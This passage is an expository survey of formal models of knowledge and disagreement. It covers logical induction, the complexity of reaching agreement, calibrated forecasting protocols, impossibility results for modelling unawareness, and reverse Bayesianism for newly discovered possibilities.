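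Impossible worlds are more useful than awareness when we want probabilities. With awareness, every state the beginner considers possible still obeys logic, so if White can force a win, this is true at all of them, and the beginner either gives it probability 1 or has no probability for it. With impossible worlds, the beginner can give it probability 0.2, but we must then say which impossible worlds the beginner considers and how likely each one is.

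### Probabilities for unproved statements

A partition model can't represent someone who is confident but not certain that an unproved conjecture is true, as mathematicians often are. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computable method for assigning probabilities to such conjectures and improving those probabilities over time.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner must buy and sell shares at the prices they name. A slow process publishes theorems one after another. The reasoner counts as a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

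This requirement has many consequences. For example, if the reasoner's prices for the statements "the nth digit of π is 7" stayed well above 10 cents as n grew, a trader could make unlimited money by repeatedly selling shares in them. The prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, as long as there is no quick way to predict the digits. Logical inductors also learn what their own current probabilities are, which gives them a kind of self-knowledge.

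A logical inductor's probabilities obey the laws of probability only in the limit of unlimited time. If Ann is a logical inductor, her probabilities for x and for "not x" need not add up to 1 on any given day, so a prediction that Section 3 derived from coherence and completeness no longer follows. Coherence in the limit alone would even let her be certain of two incompatible claims about a calculation until she finishes it. Logical inductors do better, because they learn to follow many patterns long before they can prove the individual cases. But Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how long this takes, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

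A logical inductor also makes no decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a related account of agents who repeatedly face choices, including bets on digits of π and games against one another. These agents learn to value a lottery at its average payoff, even when its outcome only looks random because they cannot compute it. The theory yields a folk theorem for games. Such theorems typically allow any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone, so we should not expect precise predictions about play.

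### Can people with limited means still agree?

Samet's version of the agreement theorem, described in Section 4, needs truth and positive introspection but not negative introspection. This is encouraging, because Geanakoplos reports Hyun Song Shin's suggestion that these two properties are all we should expect of knowledge that comes from logical deduction. But the theorem still assumes that people calculate their probabilities perfectly, and it sets no limit on how long they talk.

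In 2005 Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how much talking and calculating agreement takes. He had expected the answer to explain why honest people disagree. Instead he found that two people with a common prior come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order 1/(δε²). The amount that they know makes no difference. The idea, for people who take turns announcing their probabilities, is as follows:

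1. Suppose Ann has just said 0.9. Over all the states at which she would have said this, the event has probability 0.9. Bob's next announcement combines hers with his own information, so it may be higher or lower, but over those states it averages 0.9.
2. When numbers vary around an average, the mean of their squares exceeds the square of the average by the mean squared gap. So if Bob's number differs from Ann's by more than ε with probability above δ, the mean square of the announcements rises by more than δε².
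3. The mean square can never exceed 1, so there can be fewer than 1/(δε²) such rises.

With ε and δ both equal to 0.1, a thousand announcements are enough. If the announcements are two-bit messages instead of exact probabilities, the number needed grows by at most a constant factor.

Aaronson illustrates a strange consequence of the first step with a conversation about quantum computers. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful ones will exist by 2050, and Ann replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. She should then expect his new estimate to be 90% on average, though hardly anyone expects this in a real conversation.

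The calculations are a harder problem. If a state consists of 10,000 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^10,000 states to average over. In Aaronson's procedure, each person estimates their probability by sampling states from their cell. A small sampling error could change the message when the estimate is near the border between two messages, so people add random noise to what they announce. An observer with unlimited computing power could then hardly tell them from perfect Bayesians. The number of samples does not depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ both at 0.1, the exponent is on the order of a billion, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure is "still not practical".

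He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, which turns attention back to people's priors. The result about messages supports this well. The result about computation seems weaker evidence, since it rules out one kind of growth but still leaves more computation than anyone could do.

Without a common prior, even the number of messages needed to reach agreement can be too large. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers a person and an AI system that start from different priors and may come close to a common one by exchanging messages. Nayebi's procedure very probably brings them close to agreement, but the number of messages it may take grows in proportion to the number of states, and thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion states. Nayebi also proves that no procedure can make agreement fast when the number of tasks or participants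 is exponentially large. With limited computing power and noisy messages, the resources required grow exponentially with the number of states.

### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

Aaronson's argument uses very little of the partition model. It needs each announcement to be right on average, given the one before. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes only this and drops the assumptions of a common prior and perfect reasoning.

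In the main example, a doctor and a statistical model have different information about each patient. They take turns giving a probability, say of recovery, until their numbers are close, and the outcome becomes known later. Their forecasts are *conversation-calibrated* if they match the observed frequencies even when we group the cases by the forecast the other party gave just before. For instance, among all patients for whom the doctor said 0.6 and the model then gave 0.8, 80% should recover.

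Every disagreement then makes the forecasts more accurate. For these patients, the doctor's forecast of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.20, and the model's forecast of 0.8 has one of 0.16. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between the two forecasts, and this holds for any pair of numbers. The average error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so disagreements can rarely last long. On all but a fraction δ of days, the two forecasts come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, which matches Aaronson's bound.

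Bayesians with a correct prior meet the condition automatically. A computer can also meet it with little computation, and Collina and colleagues show how to convert any forecasting model into one that approximately meets it. But the guarantee covers only most days in a long series, so we can no longer predict how the conversation about today's patient will go unless the cases come from a known prior.

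Parties can also agree without having pooled what they know. In Liang's example in Section 4, Ann and Bob agree on 1/2 although their combined information determines the answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) excludes such cases by requiring that whenever the combined information can improve on a constant forecast, at least one party's own information can too. Under this condition, the final forecasts are about as accurate as the best ones the parties could make together. Liang's example violates the condition as badly as possible, since neither Ann's nor Bob's information alone improves on a constant forecast at all.

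Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, construct problems in which two agents with the same goal immediately agree on an action with a very low payoff. If ten bits of conversation would have been enough to find the best action, with a payoff of 1, the agreed action may have a payoff of only 1/32. Further talk can change such an agreement. Lasting agreement, which no further talk would change, has a better guarantee, since its payoff is always at least about that much. But reaching it can take a number of rounds proportional to the number of things each agent might have observed. With a million possible observations, that is on the order of a million rounds, although an agent could report its observation in twenty bits.

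The content of the messages also matters. In the setting of Collina and colleagues, the parties can reach agreement even faster by naming only the action they favour. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) shows what this can lose. In a version of its example, Ann sees the first and third of three coins and Bob sees the second. With heads counted as +1 and tails as −1, the probability that option A is correct is 0.5, plus 0.20 times the first coin, plus 0.15 times the product of the first two, plus 0.10 times the product of all three.

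Suppose the coins land heads, tails, heads. Ann says 0.70, and Bob infers that the first coin is heads. He replies 0.55, and she infers that the second is tails and arrives at the correct 0.45, so they choose option B. If they instead name only the option they favour, Ann says A and Bob says A, as he would have whatever his coin showed. Ann therefore learns nothing from him and sticks with A. Naming only options leads them to the wrong one a quarter of the time.

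Shi and colleagues also tested language models on mazes that two agents had to solve together, each seeing a different view. Asking the models for probabilities often worked no better than asking them for a move, because their stated probabilities were biased. Calibrating these probabilities consistently improved the models' decisions.

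## What if a person has not thought of every possibility?

The chess beginner in Section 7 cannot tell whether White can force a win, but has thought of the question. People also fail to know things because the question has never occurred to them. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) give an example based on a colleague's house. Someone signs a contract to have a home built without foreseeing that city regulations forbid the planned driveway.

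A client who wonders whether there is such a rule is uncertain, and can call the city or ask for a clause about who pays for a change of plan. A client who has never thought of the rule is unaware of it and will do neither. Neither client knows whether the rule exists, but only the uncertain client knows that they do not know.

Being unaware of the rule is also different from being sure that it does not exist. Someone who is sure gives the rule's existence probability 0 and its absence probability 1. The unaware client assigns no probability to either, because the client has never thought of the rule.

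### Why a partition leaves no room for unawareness

In a partition model, anyone who does not know that an event has occurred knows that they do not know it, a property called negative introspection. Let E be the event that a rule forbids the driveway. A client who does not know E must then know that they do not know it. That describes a client who wonders about the rule, but it seems absurd for one who has never thought of it.

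The obvious remedy is to drop negative introspection, as Geanakoplos did for Watson. Dekel and colleagues test this remedy on a version of the story with a dog and a cat:

- At state a there is a human intruder and the dog barks. Watson considers only a possible.
- At state b a strange dog gets in and the cat howls. Watson considers only b possible.
- At state c there is no intruder and no noise. Watson notices nothing and considers all three states possible.

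At c, Watson does not know that there is a human intruder, does not know that he does not know it, and so on at every further level. If we call him unaware of an event when he is ignorant at every level in this way, then he is unaware of {a} only at c, so "Watson is unaware of {a}" is the event {c}.

But Watson is aware of {c}. He never knows {c}, since even at c he considers a and b possible. So "Watson does not know {c}" is true at every state, and he knows whatever is true at every state. He therefore knows that he does not know {c}, which is the event that he is unaware of {a}. Watson could reasonably suspect that he has missed something, but he should not be able to name what he missed.

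### The impossibility result

Dekel and colleagues show that the problem does not depend on how we define unawareness. They write U(E) for the event that a person is unaware of E and assume only three things about it:

- **Plausibility.** Whoever is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know E.
- **KU introspection.** Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of E. If they knew it, E would have come to mind, and they would no longer be unaware of it.
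- **AU introspection.** Whoever is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Now suppose that a person is unaware of E.

1. By AU introspection, they are unaware of U(E).
2. By plausibility, applied to U(E), they do not know that they do not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, "they do not know U(E)" obtains at every state. It is therefore the event Ω.
4. So they do not know Ω.

In symbols, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω). Anyone who knows Ω, the event that always obtains, is therefore aware of everything. Watson's possibility sets do not form a partition, but he still knows Ω at every state because those sets all lie inside Ω, so dropping negative introspection is not enough to model unawareness.

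If we deny that an unaware person knows Ω, then by monotonicity that person knows nothing, because every event entails Ω and so anyone who knows an event also knows Ω. Even without monotonicity, it seems that someone who is aware of F should know that F implies F. In a state space, "F implies F" is Ω, so a person unaware of one thing would be unaware of everything.

Rathke (2023) argues in *On the state-space model of unawareness* that people with any real unawareness must violate the assumption that everyone knows Ω. Rathke concludes that nobody can use this assumption against ordinary state spaces, and proposes a revised version of it. However, if the three assumptions about unawareness are kept, a partly unaware person can know something only if monotonicity fails too.

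### Must the assumptions hold at every state?

Step 3 of the derivation uses KU introspection at all states, including those that represent only what the person cannot rule out. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, ask why it should hold at those states. As Lederman did for the agreement theorem (Section 6), they require the three assumptions only at *real* states, the ones that represent situations we want to describe.

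By steps 1 and 2, an unaware person does not know that they do not know U(E). So if the assumptions hold at a real state, there is another state, which the person cannot rule out, where they do know U(E) and KU introspection fails.

One of their models has four states, of which only state 1 is real. At state 1 the person considers all four states possible, and at each of the others they consider only the true state possible. The person is aware of {1} and {2, 3, 4} at every state, but at state 1 they cannot divide {2, 3, 4} any further. At each of states 2, 3 and 4, they can also separate the true state from the other two in that set.

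The person is then unaware of {2} at states 1, 3 and 4. At state 1 they do not know {2}, do not know that they do not know it, and are unaware of their unawareness, as the assumptions require. At state 3 they know that they are unaware of {2}. This would make no sense if state 3 described a person, but it does not. The derivation fails at step 3, because the event "they do not know U({2})" is {1, 2} and not Ω. At state 1 the person also knows that they are unaware of *something*, though there is no particular event they know they are unaware of.

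This is a good answer to the theorem as stated, but it means that the assumptions about unawareness cannot be common knowledge, because the person at state 1 cannot rule out states where one of them fails. The axioms of a partition model, by contrast, are always common knowledge.

Fritz and Lederman also found a simpler impossibility result, whose assumptions need to hold at only one state. Suppose anyone aware of an event is aware of its negation, and anyone aware of "E and F" is aware of both E and F. Take someone who is aware of E. E is the same event as "E and Ω", so they are aware of Ω, and hence of its negation, the empty event. For every event F, the empty event is the same as "the empty event and F", so they are aware of F.

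Ordinary state spaces can therefore represent unawareness only if people can be aware of "E and F" without being aware of F. Whether this is acceptable depends on what awareness is. If it means being able to process a sentence, this seems wrong, since anyone who can process "x and y" can presumably process y. But if it means attending to an event, or having the concepts to think of it, it is doubtful that being aware of "E and F" requires being aware of F, because an event does not have parts in the way a sentence does. For example, "the dog barked" is the same event as "the dog barked, and if Holmes is smoking a pipe then the dog barked", and a detective can attend to the barking without thinking about the pipe.

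### States that leave some questions open

*A partial-state space model of unawareness* also relies on the difference between events and sentences, but it allows states to be partial. Its simplest example has three states, which are "the dog barked", "the dog did not bark", and a partial state that leaves the matter open. The negation of an event holds at a state only if no way of filling in the state makes the event hold. At the partial state, therefore, neither "the dog barked" nor its negation holds. States in this model are still coherent, but they need not be complete.

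Watson is aware of an event if he can divide every state he is aware of into the case where the event holds and the case where it does not. When the dog is silent, he is aware only of the partial state. He cannot divide it by whether the dog barks, so he is unaware of that event.

In this model Watson never knows that he is unaware of the barking. When the dog barks he is aware of the barking, and when the dog is silent he is unaware of his unawareness. So "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the barking" is Ω, and he knows Ω. Plausibility then implies that he is aware of his unawareness. The paper rejects that conclusion because Watson may know Ω only as "it is raining or it is not", which has nothing to do with dogs. Similarly, a student can be aware of the number 1 without having thought of 17, although 1 is 17 divided by 17. The other assumptions are compatible with unawareness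 if we waive the second half of plausibility for events that a person could never know.

That seems to me the most convincing diagnosis of the theorem.

The paper also objects to a common definition, due to Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini, under which a person is unaware of E exactly when they do not know E and do not know that they do not know it. Suppose an investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, but the firm is hiding its losses by a kind of fraud he has never heard of. He does not know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he does not know, because he believes that he does. By this definition he is unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he has thought about it and the possibility he has missed is the fraud.

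### State spaces of different richness

In applications, economists most often use the approach from *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004), which replaces the single state space with several, ordered by how much their states can express. The following example applies this idea to Holmes and Watson, using the numbers from *Unawareness of Theorems* (Galanis, 2011). An intruder always makes the dog bark, but the dog sometimes barks for other reasons.

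| Rich state | Probability | Corresponding poor state |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder, dog barked | 1/2 | Intruder |
| No intruder, dog barked | 1/4 | No intruder |
| No intruder, dog silent | 1/4 | No intruder |

Deleting the answer about the dog turns each rich state into a poor one, so each of the two poor states has probability 1/2. Holmes's possibility sets consist of rich states. Watson has not thought about the dog, and his possibility set always consists of both poor states.

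Both rich and poor states can belong to the event "There was an intruder". "The dog barked" and its negation contain only rich states, so the poor states belong to neither. A person is unaware of an event when their possibility set lies in a space that cannot express it.

All three assumptions of Dekel and colleagues hold in this model, and everyone knows the event that contains every state of every space. The derivation fails because there is more than one "event that always obtains". The event that Watson knows he is unaware of the barking is empty, but it is an event about the dog, so its negation contains only the states that can express something about the dog. By step 4, Watson does not know this negation, which is true and does not contradict his knowing the event that contains every state. Truth, positive introspection and monotonicity still hold, as does negative introspection for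 whatever a person is aware of.

Holmes can also reason about Watson's unawareness, because at every rich state Watson's possibility set lies in the poor space. Watson cannot do the same for Holmes. The drawback is that events no longer obey ordinary logic. In ordinary logic, "there was an intruder, and either there was an intruder or the dog barked" is the same event as "there was an intruder". Here the first event excludes the poor states because it mentions the dog.

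### Holmes offers Watson a bet

Suppose that the dog was silent. Holmes concludes that there was no intruder, and offers Watson an even-money bet on it.

If Watson is only uncertain, say because he slept through the night, the three rich states are enough and the usual reasoning applies. He gives "no intruder" probability 1/2, so the bet looks fair. But he can ask why Holmes is offering it. Had the dog barked, Holmes would have given "no intruder" only 1/3 and would not have offered the bet. Watson infers that the dog was silent, becomes certain that there was no intruder, and refuses the bet.

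An unaware Watson cannot make this inference, since he has no state in which Holmes learns anything from a dog. In Galanis's model, Watson thinks that Holmes also considers both poor states possible, so he takes Holmes's posterior to be 1/2, like his own. Galanis proves that the agreement theorem still holds for posteriors described in the richest space that everyone is commonly aware of. Here that is the poor space, where both posteriors are 1/2. But Holmes's actual posterior is 1 while Watson's is 1/2, so they can agree to disagree, and they can bet.

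The no-trade result fails only in a limited sense. At even money Watson is indifferent, so he will refuse the bet if he dislikes risk at all. If Holmes offers him better odds, Watson expects to gain, but he must then wonder why Holmes would offer them if his posterior were 1/2.

In an example by Heifetz and colleagues, which Galanis discusses, both sides expect to gain from a trade. A firm is worth 80 or 100. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would cost 20, and a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add 20, but neither is aware of the other's possibility. If the two values are equally likely, and the lawsuit and the innovation each have a probability of one half, the owner values the firm at 80 and the buyer at 100. Each thinks the other values it at 90. At a price of 90, both expect to gain 10, and each believes the other is indifferent.

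Fritz and Lederman show that trade can also occur in a single state space. In their example, a gamble pays 1, 5, 7, 5 and 1 in states 1 to 5, which are equally likely. At state 1 Alice considers states 1, 2 and 3 possible, at state 5 she considers 3, 4 and 5 possible, and otherwise she knows the state. She therefore always expects more than 4 from the gamble, while Bob, who has no information, expects 3.8. It is common knowledge that she would pay 4 for it and he would accept. But Alice's possibility sets overlap, like those of the gambler in Section 3, and this overlap alone is enough to produce the trade. The example therefore shows that the assumptions about unawareness do not prevent speculation, but it does not show that unawareness causes it.

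### What people conclude about one another

Galanis's model also changes what people can know about others' knowledge. Heifetz and colleagues require a person's knowledge in the poor space to match their knowledge in the rich one, apart from what the poor space cannot express. This requirement cannot hold for Holmes, because the poor state "no intruder" corresponds to one rich state where he knows that there was no intruder and another where he does not. Galanis drops the requirement, so Watson can be sure that Holmes does not know there was no intruder.

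Two people can then disagree about what a third person knows. Suppose Ann is in a basement without windows while it rains. Bob therefore "knows" that she does not know it is raining. But Cath is aware of a computer in the basement that shows pictures from a camera outside, and she knows that Ann has checked it, so she knows that Ann does know. This is impossible in a partition model, because whatever people know is true.

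Galanis keeps the truth property by applying it separately in each space. If the only possibilities were those Bob is aware of, Ann would not know. It seems more natural to say that Bob has a false belief. Still, the only such error the model allows is to wrongly think that others don't know something. Whatever people know about what others do know is true.

### Contracts

The unaware client will not ask for a clause about the driveway, and Halpern and Piermont (2018), in *Partial Awareness*, show when this matters. In their example, a buyer wants one type of quantum computer but not another. If she is only uncertain which type the seller has, she can sign a contract that makes the sale conditional on the type, and it does not matter what the seller knows or admits. If she is unaware of the property that distinguishes the types, she cannot write that condition.

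The buyer's unawareness does no harm if she knows that the seller understands the difference and can explain it credibly, because she can refuse to buy until the seller explains. It can harm her if she does not know what the seller is aware of, because she may then learn nothing from the seller's silence.

She may still be able to protect herself if she is *partially aware*, meaning that she has a concept without knowing the properties that define it. Suppose she learns that another company sells only the type of computer she does not want. She can then demand the right to return hers if it is the same type as theirs, although she cannot say what that type is. Similarly, a client who has never thought of driveways can ask the builder to bear the cost of "any city rule that affects the plan".

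## Can the model handle possibilities that nobody can list in advance?

The client in Section 8 could have learned about the driveway rule by calling the city, but sometimes nobody knows the missing possibility. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus. Before he sailed, he presumably considered reaching India, turning back, losing some ships and sinking. He could not have listed the discovery of a new continent. An economist in Spain who modelled the voyage could not have listed it either, so no state in the model would have described what happened.

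The economists Abigail Devereaux and Roger Koppl argue in *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* that economies are full of possibilities that nobody can list in advance, because people keep inventing and discovering things. They hold that Aumann's model makes predictions only because its states are consistent, coherent and complete, and because everyone reasons about the same states. They say that when new possibilities keep appearing, these properties hold only within one person's picture of the world at one time.

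### Devereaux and Koppl's argument

At any time, a person in their framework has a vocabulary of basic predicates, a theory of cause and effect that uses this vocabulary, and a model for making decisions that fits the theory. Together these make up what is possible for that person. The person's next vocabulary, theory and model are the "adjacent possible", a term from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. The process is open-ended if every step adds at least one new predicate, and a step happens whenever the person has to revise their theory. The argument then runs as follows:

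1. Each person believes that their theory is consistent and settles every question about the world as they know it.
2. The next theory contains a predicate that the present one lacks, so nobody can derive the next theory from the present one.
3. Measured against the whole universe, the states a person can describe are therefore coherent but incomplete, and they lack some tautologies.
4. People come across different novelties and revise their theories differently, so in general Ann's list of possible states differs from Bob's.
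5. What Ann thinks Bob knows, what she thinks he thinks she knows, and so on, will then generally not match Bob's version. So common knowledge is generally impossible, and people can agree to disagree.

Devereaux and Koppl conclude that only someone outside an open-ended system could have a complete and correct theory of it. They call this "frame relativity" and take it to predict that experts will fail, even when they all agree. In their view, better computers and AI would not help. Since common knowledge does not arise automatically, people need markets, laws, religions and shared tastes to coordinate their plans.

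In July 2025 the EconPapers catalogue still listed *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* only as a working paper, with one citation, and nobody seems to have published a reply. The *Journal of Evolutionary Economics* has published a related article, *Creative evolution in economics* (Devereaux, Koppl and Kauffman, 2024), which starts from a similar account of possibilities that nobody can list.

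### Does the argument touch Aumann's states?

Aumann's states are consistent, coherent and complete, but a person's knowledge is usually far from complete. When the die shows three, the state determines whether the number is three or less, but Ann does not know whether it is. Ann and Bob know different things at almost every state of the die example, although Devereaux and Koppl write that in the standard theory "different individuals have one mind".

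Aumann's agents share a language and its tautologies, which imply nothing about the weather or the location of continents. Devereaux and Koppl treat the tautologies as if they included the basic predicates and laws of the universe, in which case the agents would share a huge amount of knowledge.

The claims about common knowledge depend on step 4, that people's lists differ. Devereaux and Koppl call this a conjecture and only sketch a proof, in which one person meets a new predicate and the other does not. Even if people's lists do differ, step 5 does not follow. Suppose Ann's vocabulary has the letters x and y, and Bob's has x and z. Announcing x in front of both can still make it common knowledge, since neither needs the other's extra letter to understand it. Their proof ends with the weaker claim that we cannot simply presume common knowledge, which seems right.

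The claim about agreeing to disagree has a different problem. Agreeing to disagree in Aumann's sense requires common knowledge of the disagreement. If common knowledge were impossible, people could only disagree without it, which his theorem allows.

Some of the printed definitions are also wrong. A theory counts as consistent if there is no sentence that it both proves and does not prove. No theory could do both, so even a theory that proves "it is raining" and "it is not raining" passes. The definition should exclude theories that prove both a sentence and its negation. The definition of completeness has a similar slip. These look like misprints, since the proofs mostly use the usual meanings. A more serious error is defining a decidable theory as one whose theorems a computer can list. A computer can list the theorems of standard arithmetic, which is a well-known undecidable theory.

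### Does Gödel's theorem apply?

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, in its modern form, applies to consistent theories that contain enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Every such theory has a sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove. Devereaux and Koppl assume that people's theories contain arithmetic, as theories in physics do. They use Gödel's theorem to argue that nobody can reach the full truth by extending a theory one step at a time.

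Aumann's language has no numbers and no way to write "for every number". With finitely many people, a computer can also determine whether any formula is a tautology (Section 7). So Gödel's theorem does not apply to Aumann's logic.

Adding arithmetic to the language would not make complete states impossible either. A state is a list of everything that holds, so it does not have to follow from a few axioms. For example, the list of all true sentences of arithmetic is complete and consistent. Gödel's theorem implies only that no computer program can produce this list. That limits what people can work out, which was already a problem for the chess beginner in Section 7.

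Gödel's theorem is a bigger problem for Devereaux and Koppl's own framework. They suppose that a person's theory contains arithmetic and that the person believes the theory settles every question about their known world. If a computer could list the theory's axioms, the theorem implies that this belief is false.

### Who supplies the letters?

Adding new vocabulary does little harm to Aumann's construction. If we add a letter z to the language, no old formula becomes a tautology as a result. When a derivation of an old formula uses z, we can replace z with an old letter x throughout. The axioms are still axioms, the rules still apply, and the last line is unchanged because it never contained z, so the old formula was already a tautology. Every old state is therefore still consistent and is contained in at least one new state.

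Adding a new letter therefore splits the old states without ruling any out. With one person, a second letter turns the four states of Section 2 into 32. Each of the two states where Ann knows whether x holds splits into four, and each of the other two splits into twelve. Anything an analyst had already deduced about x remains correct.

Columbus's case is worse, because the assumption that the voyage would end in one of the listed ways turned out to be false. That assumption was part of the description of the voyage, not a tautology. Devereaux and Koppl draw the same distinction, between a theory that stays consistent but is no longer complete and one that new observations contradict.

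Their one remaining criticism is that somebody has to supply the letters. The canonical model contains every state that the alphabet can express, but the construction does not determine which letters to include. An analyst who has no letter for a new continent cannot assign it a probability. This limits experts too, but less than Devereaux and Koppl suggest, because an expert can still answer questions in today's vocabulary, such as who will answer yes in the muddy children puzzle.

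Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, agree that most interesting decision problems do not come with a list of states. In their approach, people choose between programs, written instructions such as "if the price falls, buy". The states are part of the analyst's account of a person's choices, as are the person's probabilities and utilities. Two people facing the same problem may therefore use different states, but an analyst has to see some of their choices before working out what those states are.

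### Small worlds

The usual defence is that the alphabet only has to cover what matters for the question at hand. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that in Leonard Savage's theory, a state needs just enough detail to determine the consequences of each act. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can leave out the locations of the continents. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) reports that Savage meant his theory only for such "small worlds". In a "big world", it is hard to list the states or form a prior over them.

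*Learning in a Small/Big World* redefines the distinction between small and big worlds by comparing the number of possible states with a person's ability to keep track of them, so the same world may be small for one person and big for another.

We can safely leave out a detail only if we know that it would not change the decision. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, describes an agency deciding whether to deepen a village well. Suppose the work costs 50 and the extra water is worth 80, so the agency should go ahead. Then someone points out that the well might draw water from under neighbouring villages. If this has probability 1/2 and would cost the neighbours 70, the average loss to them is 35, so the project now loses 5 on average.

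If the figure of 80 had already been an average that allowed for the neighbours' losses, splitting the state in two would have changed nothing. In an ideal small world, every consideration missing from the model is already implicit in it in this way. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) criticises Savage for retreating to this ideal. Instead, it proposes accepting that further detail can change a decision, and enlarging the small world as one goes along.

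The defence works well when we know roughly what we are leaving out, but nobody can judge the relevance of a possibility they have never thought of.

### Reverse Bayesianism

If new possibilities can turn up, a useful model should at least predict how people's beliefs will change when they do. Karni and Vierø define a state by which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two possible consequences give 2 × 2 = 4 states. These states are coherent, because no act has two consequences at once, and complete with respect to the listed acts.

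Adding a third consequence raises the number of states from four to 3 × 3 = 9, including the original four. Adding a third act instead raises it to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, since each original state splits in two according to what the new act would lead to.

People can also discover that something they had ruled out is possible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The bowls and the fever were both familiar, so no new state was needed, but the doctors gave zero probability to the state where the bowls cause the fever, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

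Karni and Vierø's rule for all these cases is *reverse Bayesianism*. When someone becomes aware of new possibilities, the probabilities of the old ones shrink by the same factor to make room, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose Columbus starts with the probabilities in the first column, then thinks of a new continent and gives it a probability of 0.4.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
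| Reaches India | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Turns back | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Sinks | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Finds a new continent | not listed | 0.40 |

The probabilities of the three old outcomes now add up to 0.6 instead of 1, but they are still in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If Columbus later learned that there was no new continent, ordinary conditioning would restore the probabilities in the first column.

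Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on choice. One is that a person's ranking of lotteries with known odds does not depend on which acts are under consideration. The rule can also be used to predict the value of bets. A ticket that pays 8 if Columbus reaches India is worth 4 on average before the discovery and 2.40 after it. Another ticket pays 8 if he reaches India, pays nothing if he turns back, and refunds its price otherwise. Its fair price is 5 both before and after the discovery.

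The rule does not predict the 0.4. Karni and Vierø themselves say it helps to predict behaviour "at least partially" when something unforeseen occurs.

### When a discovery is also news

Keeping the old probability ratios makes sense if discovering the new possibility gives no information about the old ones. But learning that a continent might block the westward route to India makes reaching India less likely relative to turning back. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) therefore separates two steps. The person first extends their beliefs to include the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then conditions on whatever the discovery reveals. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the discovery reveals nothing further.

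In the model of Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), a discovery can rule out states that seemed possible before. If the continent blocked the route, the probability of reaching India would drop to zero, and only the 3 : 2 ratio between turning back and sinking would stay the same. With the new continent still at 0.4, turning back would have probability 0.36 and sinking 0.24.

In a game, a player may learn of a new possibility from another player who has reasons for revealing it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a principal, such as a client, who offers contracts to an agent with private costs. The agent can make the principal aware of costs she had not thought of. If a builder mentions that foundations can be much more expensive than the client supposed, she should ask which builders would want her to know this. The answer may conflict with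 the ratios between her old probabilities, so the paper applies reverse Bayesianism only to the types of agent that she cannot rule out.

In the experiment in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), participants did not systematically depart from the rule when the changed world still contained elements of the old one, which supports Karni and Vierø. When a change of regime was possible, participants eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one. This looks more like the wholesale revision of theories that Devereaux and Koppl describe, and no rule about old ratios can predict what the new model will be.

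### Expecting something new

People who have been surprised before may expect further surprises, even if they cannot describe them. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) studies someone who samples objects, some of which may be of a kind never seen before. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen six robins and three wrens. Under one common statistical rule, the next bird has a 6/10 probability of being a robin, 3/10 of being a wren and 1/10 of being a new species. If it turns out to be a finch, the probabilities become 6/11 for a robin, 3/11 for a wren, 1/11 for another finch and 1/11 for another new species. Robins remain twice as likely as wrens, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

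In the birdwatching example, the model does give a probability to something that nobody can list. This works because birdwatching is repetitive, so past surprises help predict future ones, whereas Columbus had no comparable record of voyages.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes a different constraint, from earlier work by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson. A person's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have after their awareness grows. If Ann gives rain a probability of 0.7 but expects further thought to bring her down to 0.5 on average, she should lower it to 0.5 now. New ideas may still change her probability a lot, but she should not expect them to raise or lower it on average.

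Many models leave out the agent's expectation that her list of possibilities may be incomplete. The basic agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) experiments to learn what causes what. She is always certain that the truth is among the causal models she currently considers, however often surprises force her to give up her beliefs. An extended version of the agent suspects that her list is incomplete, but she cannot give the missing models a little probability because she does not know what they are.

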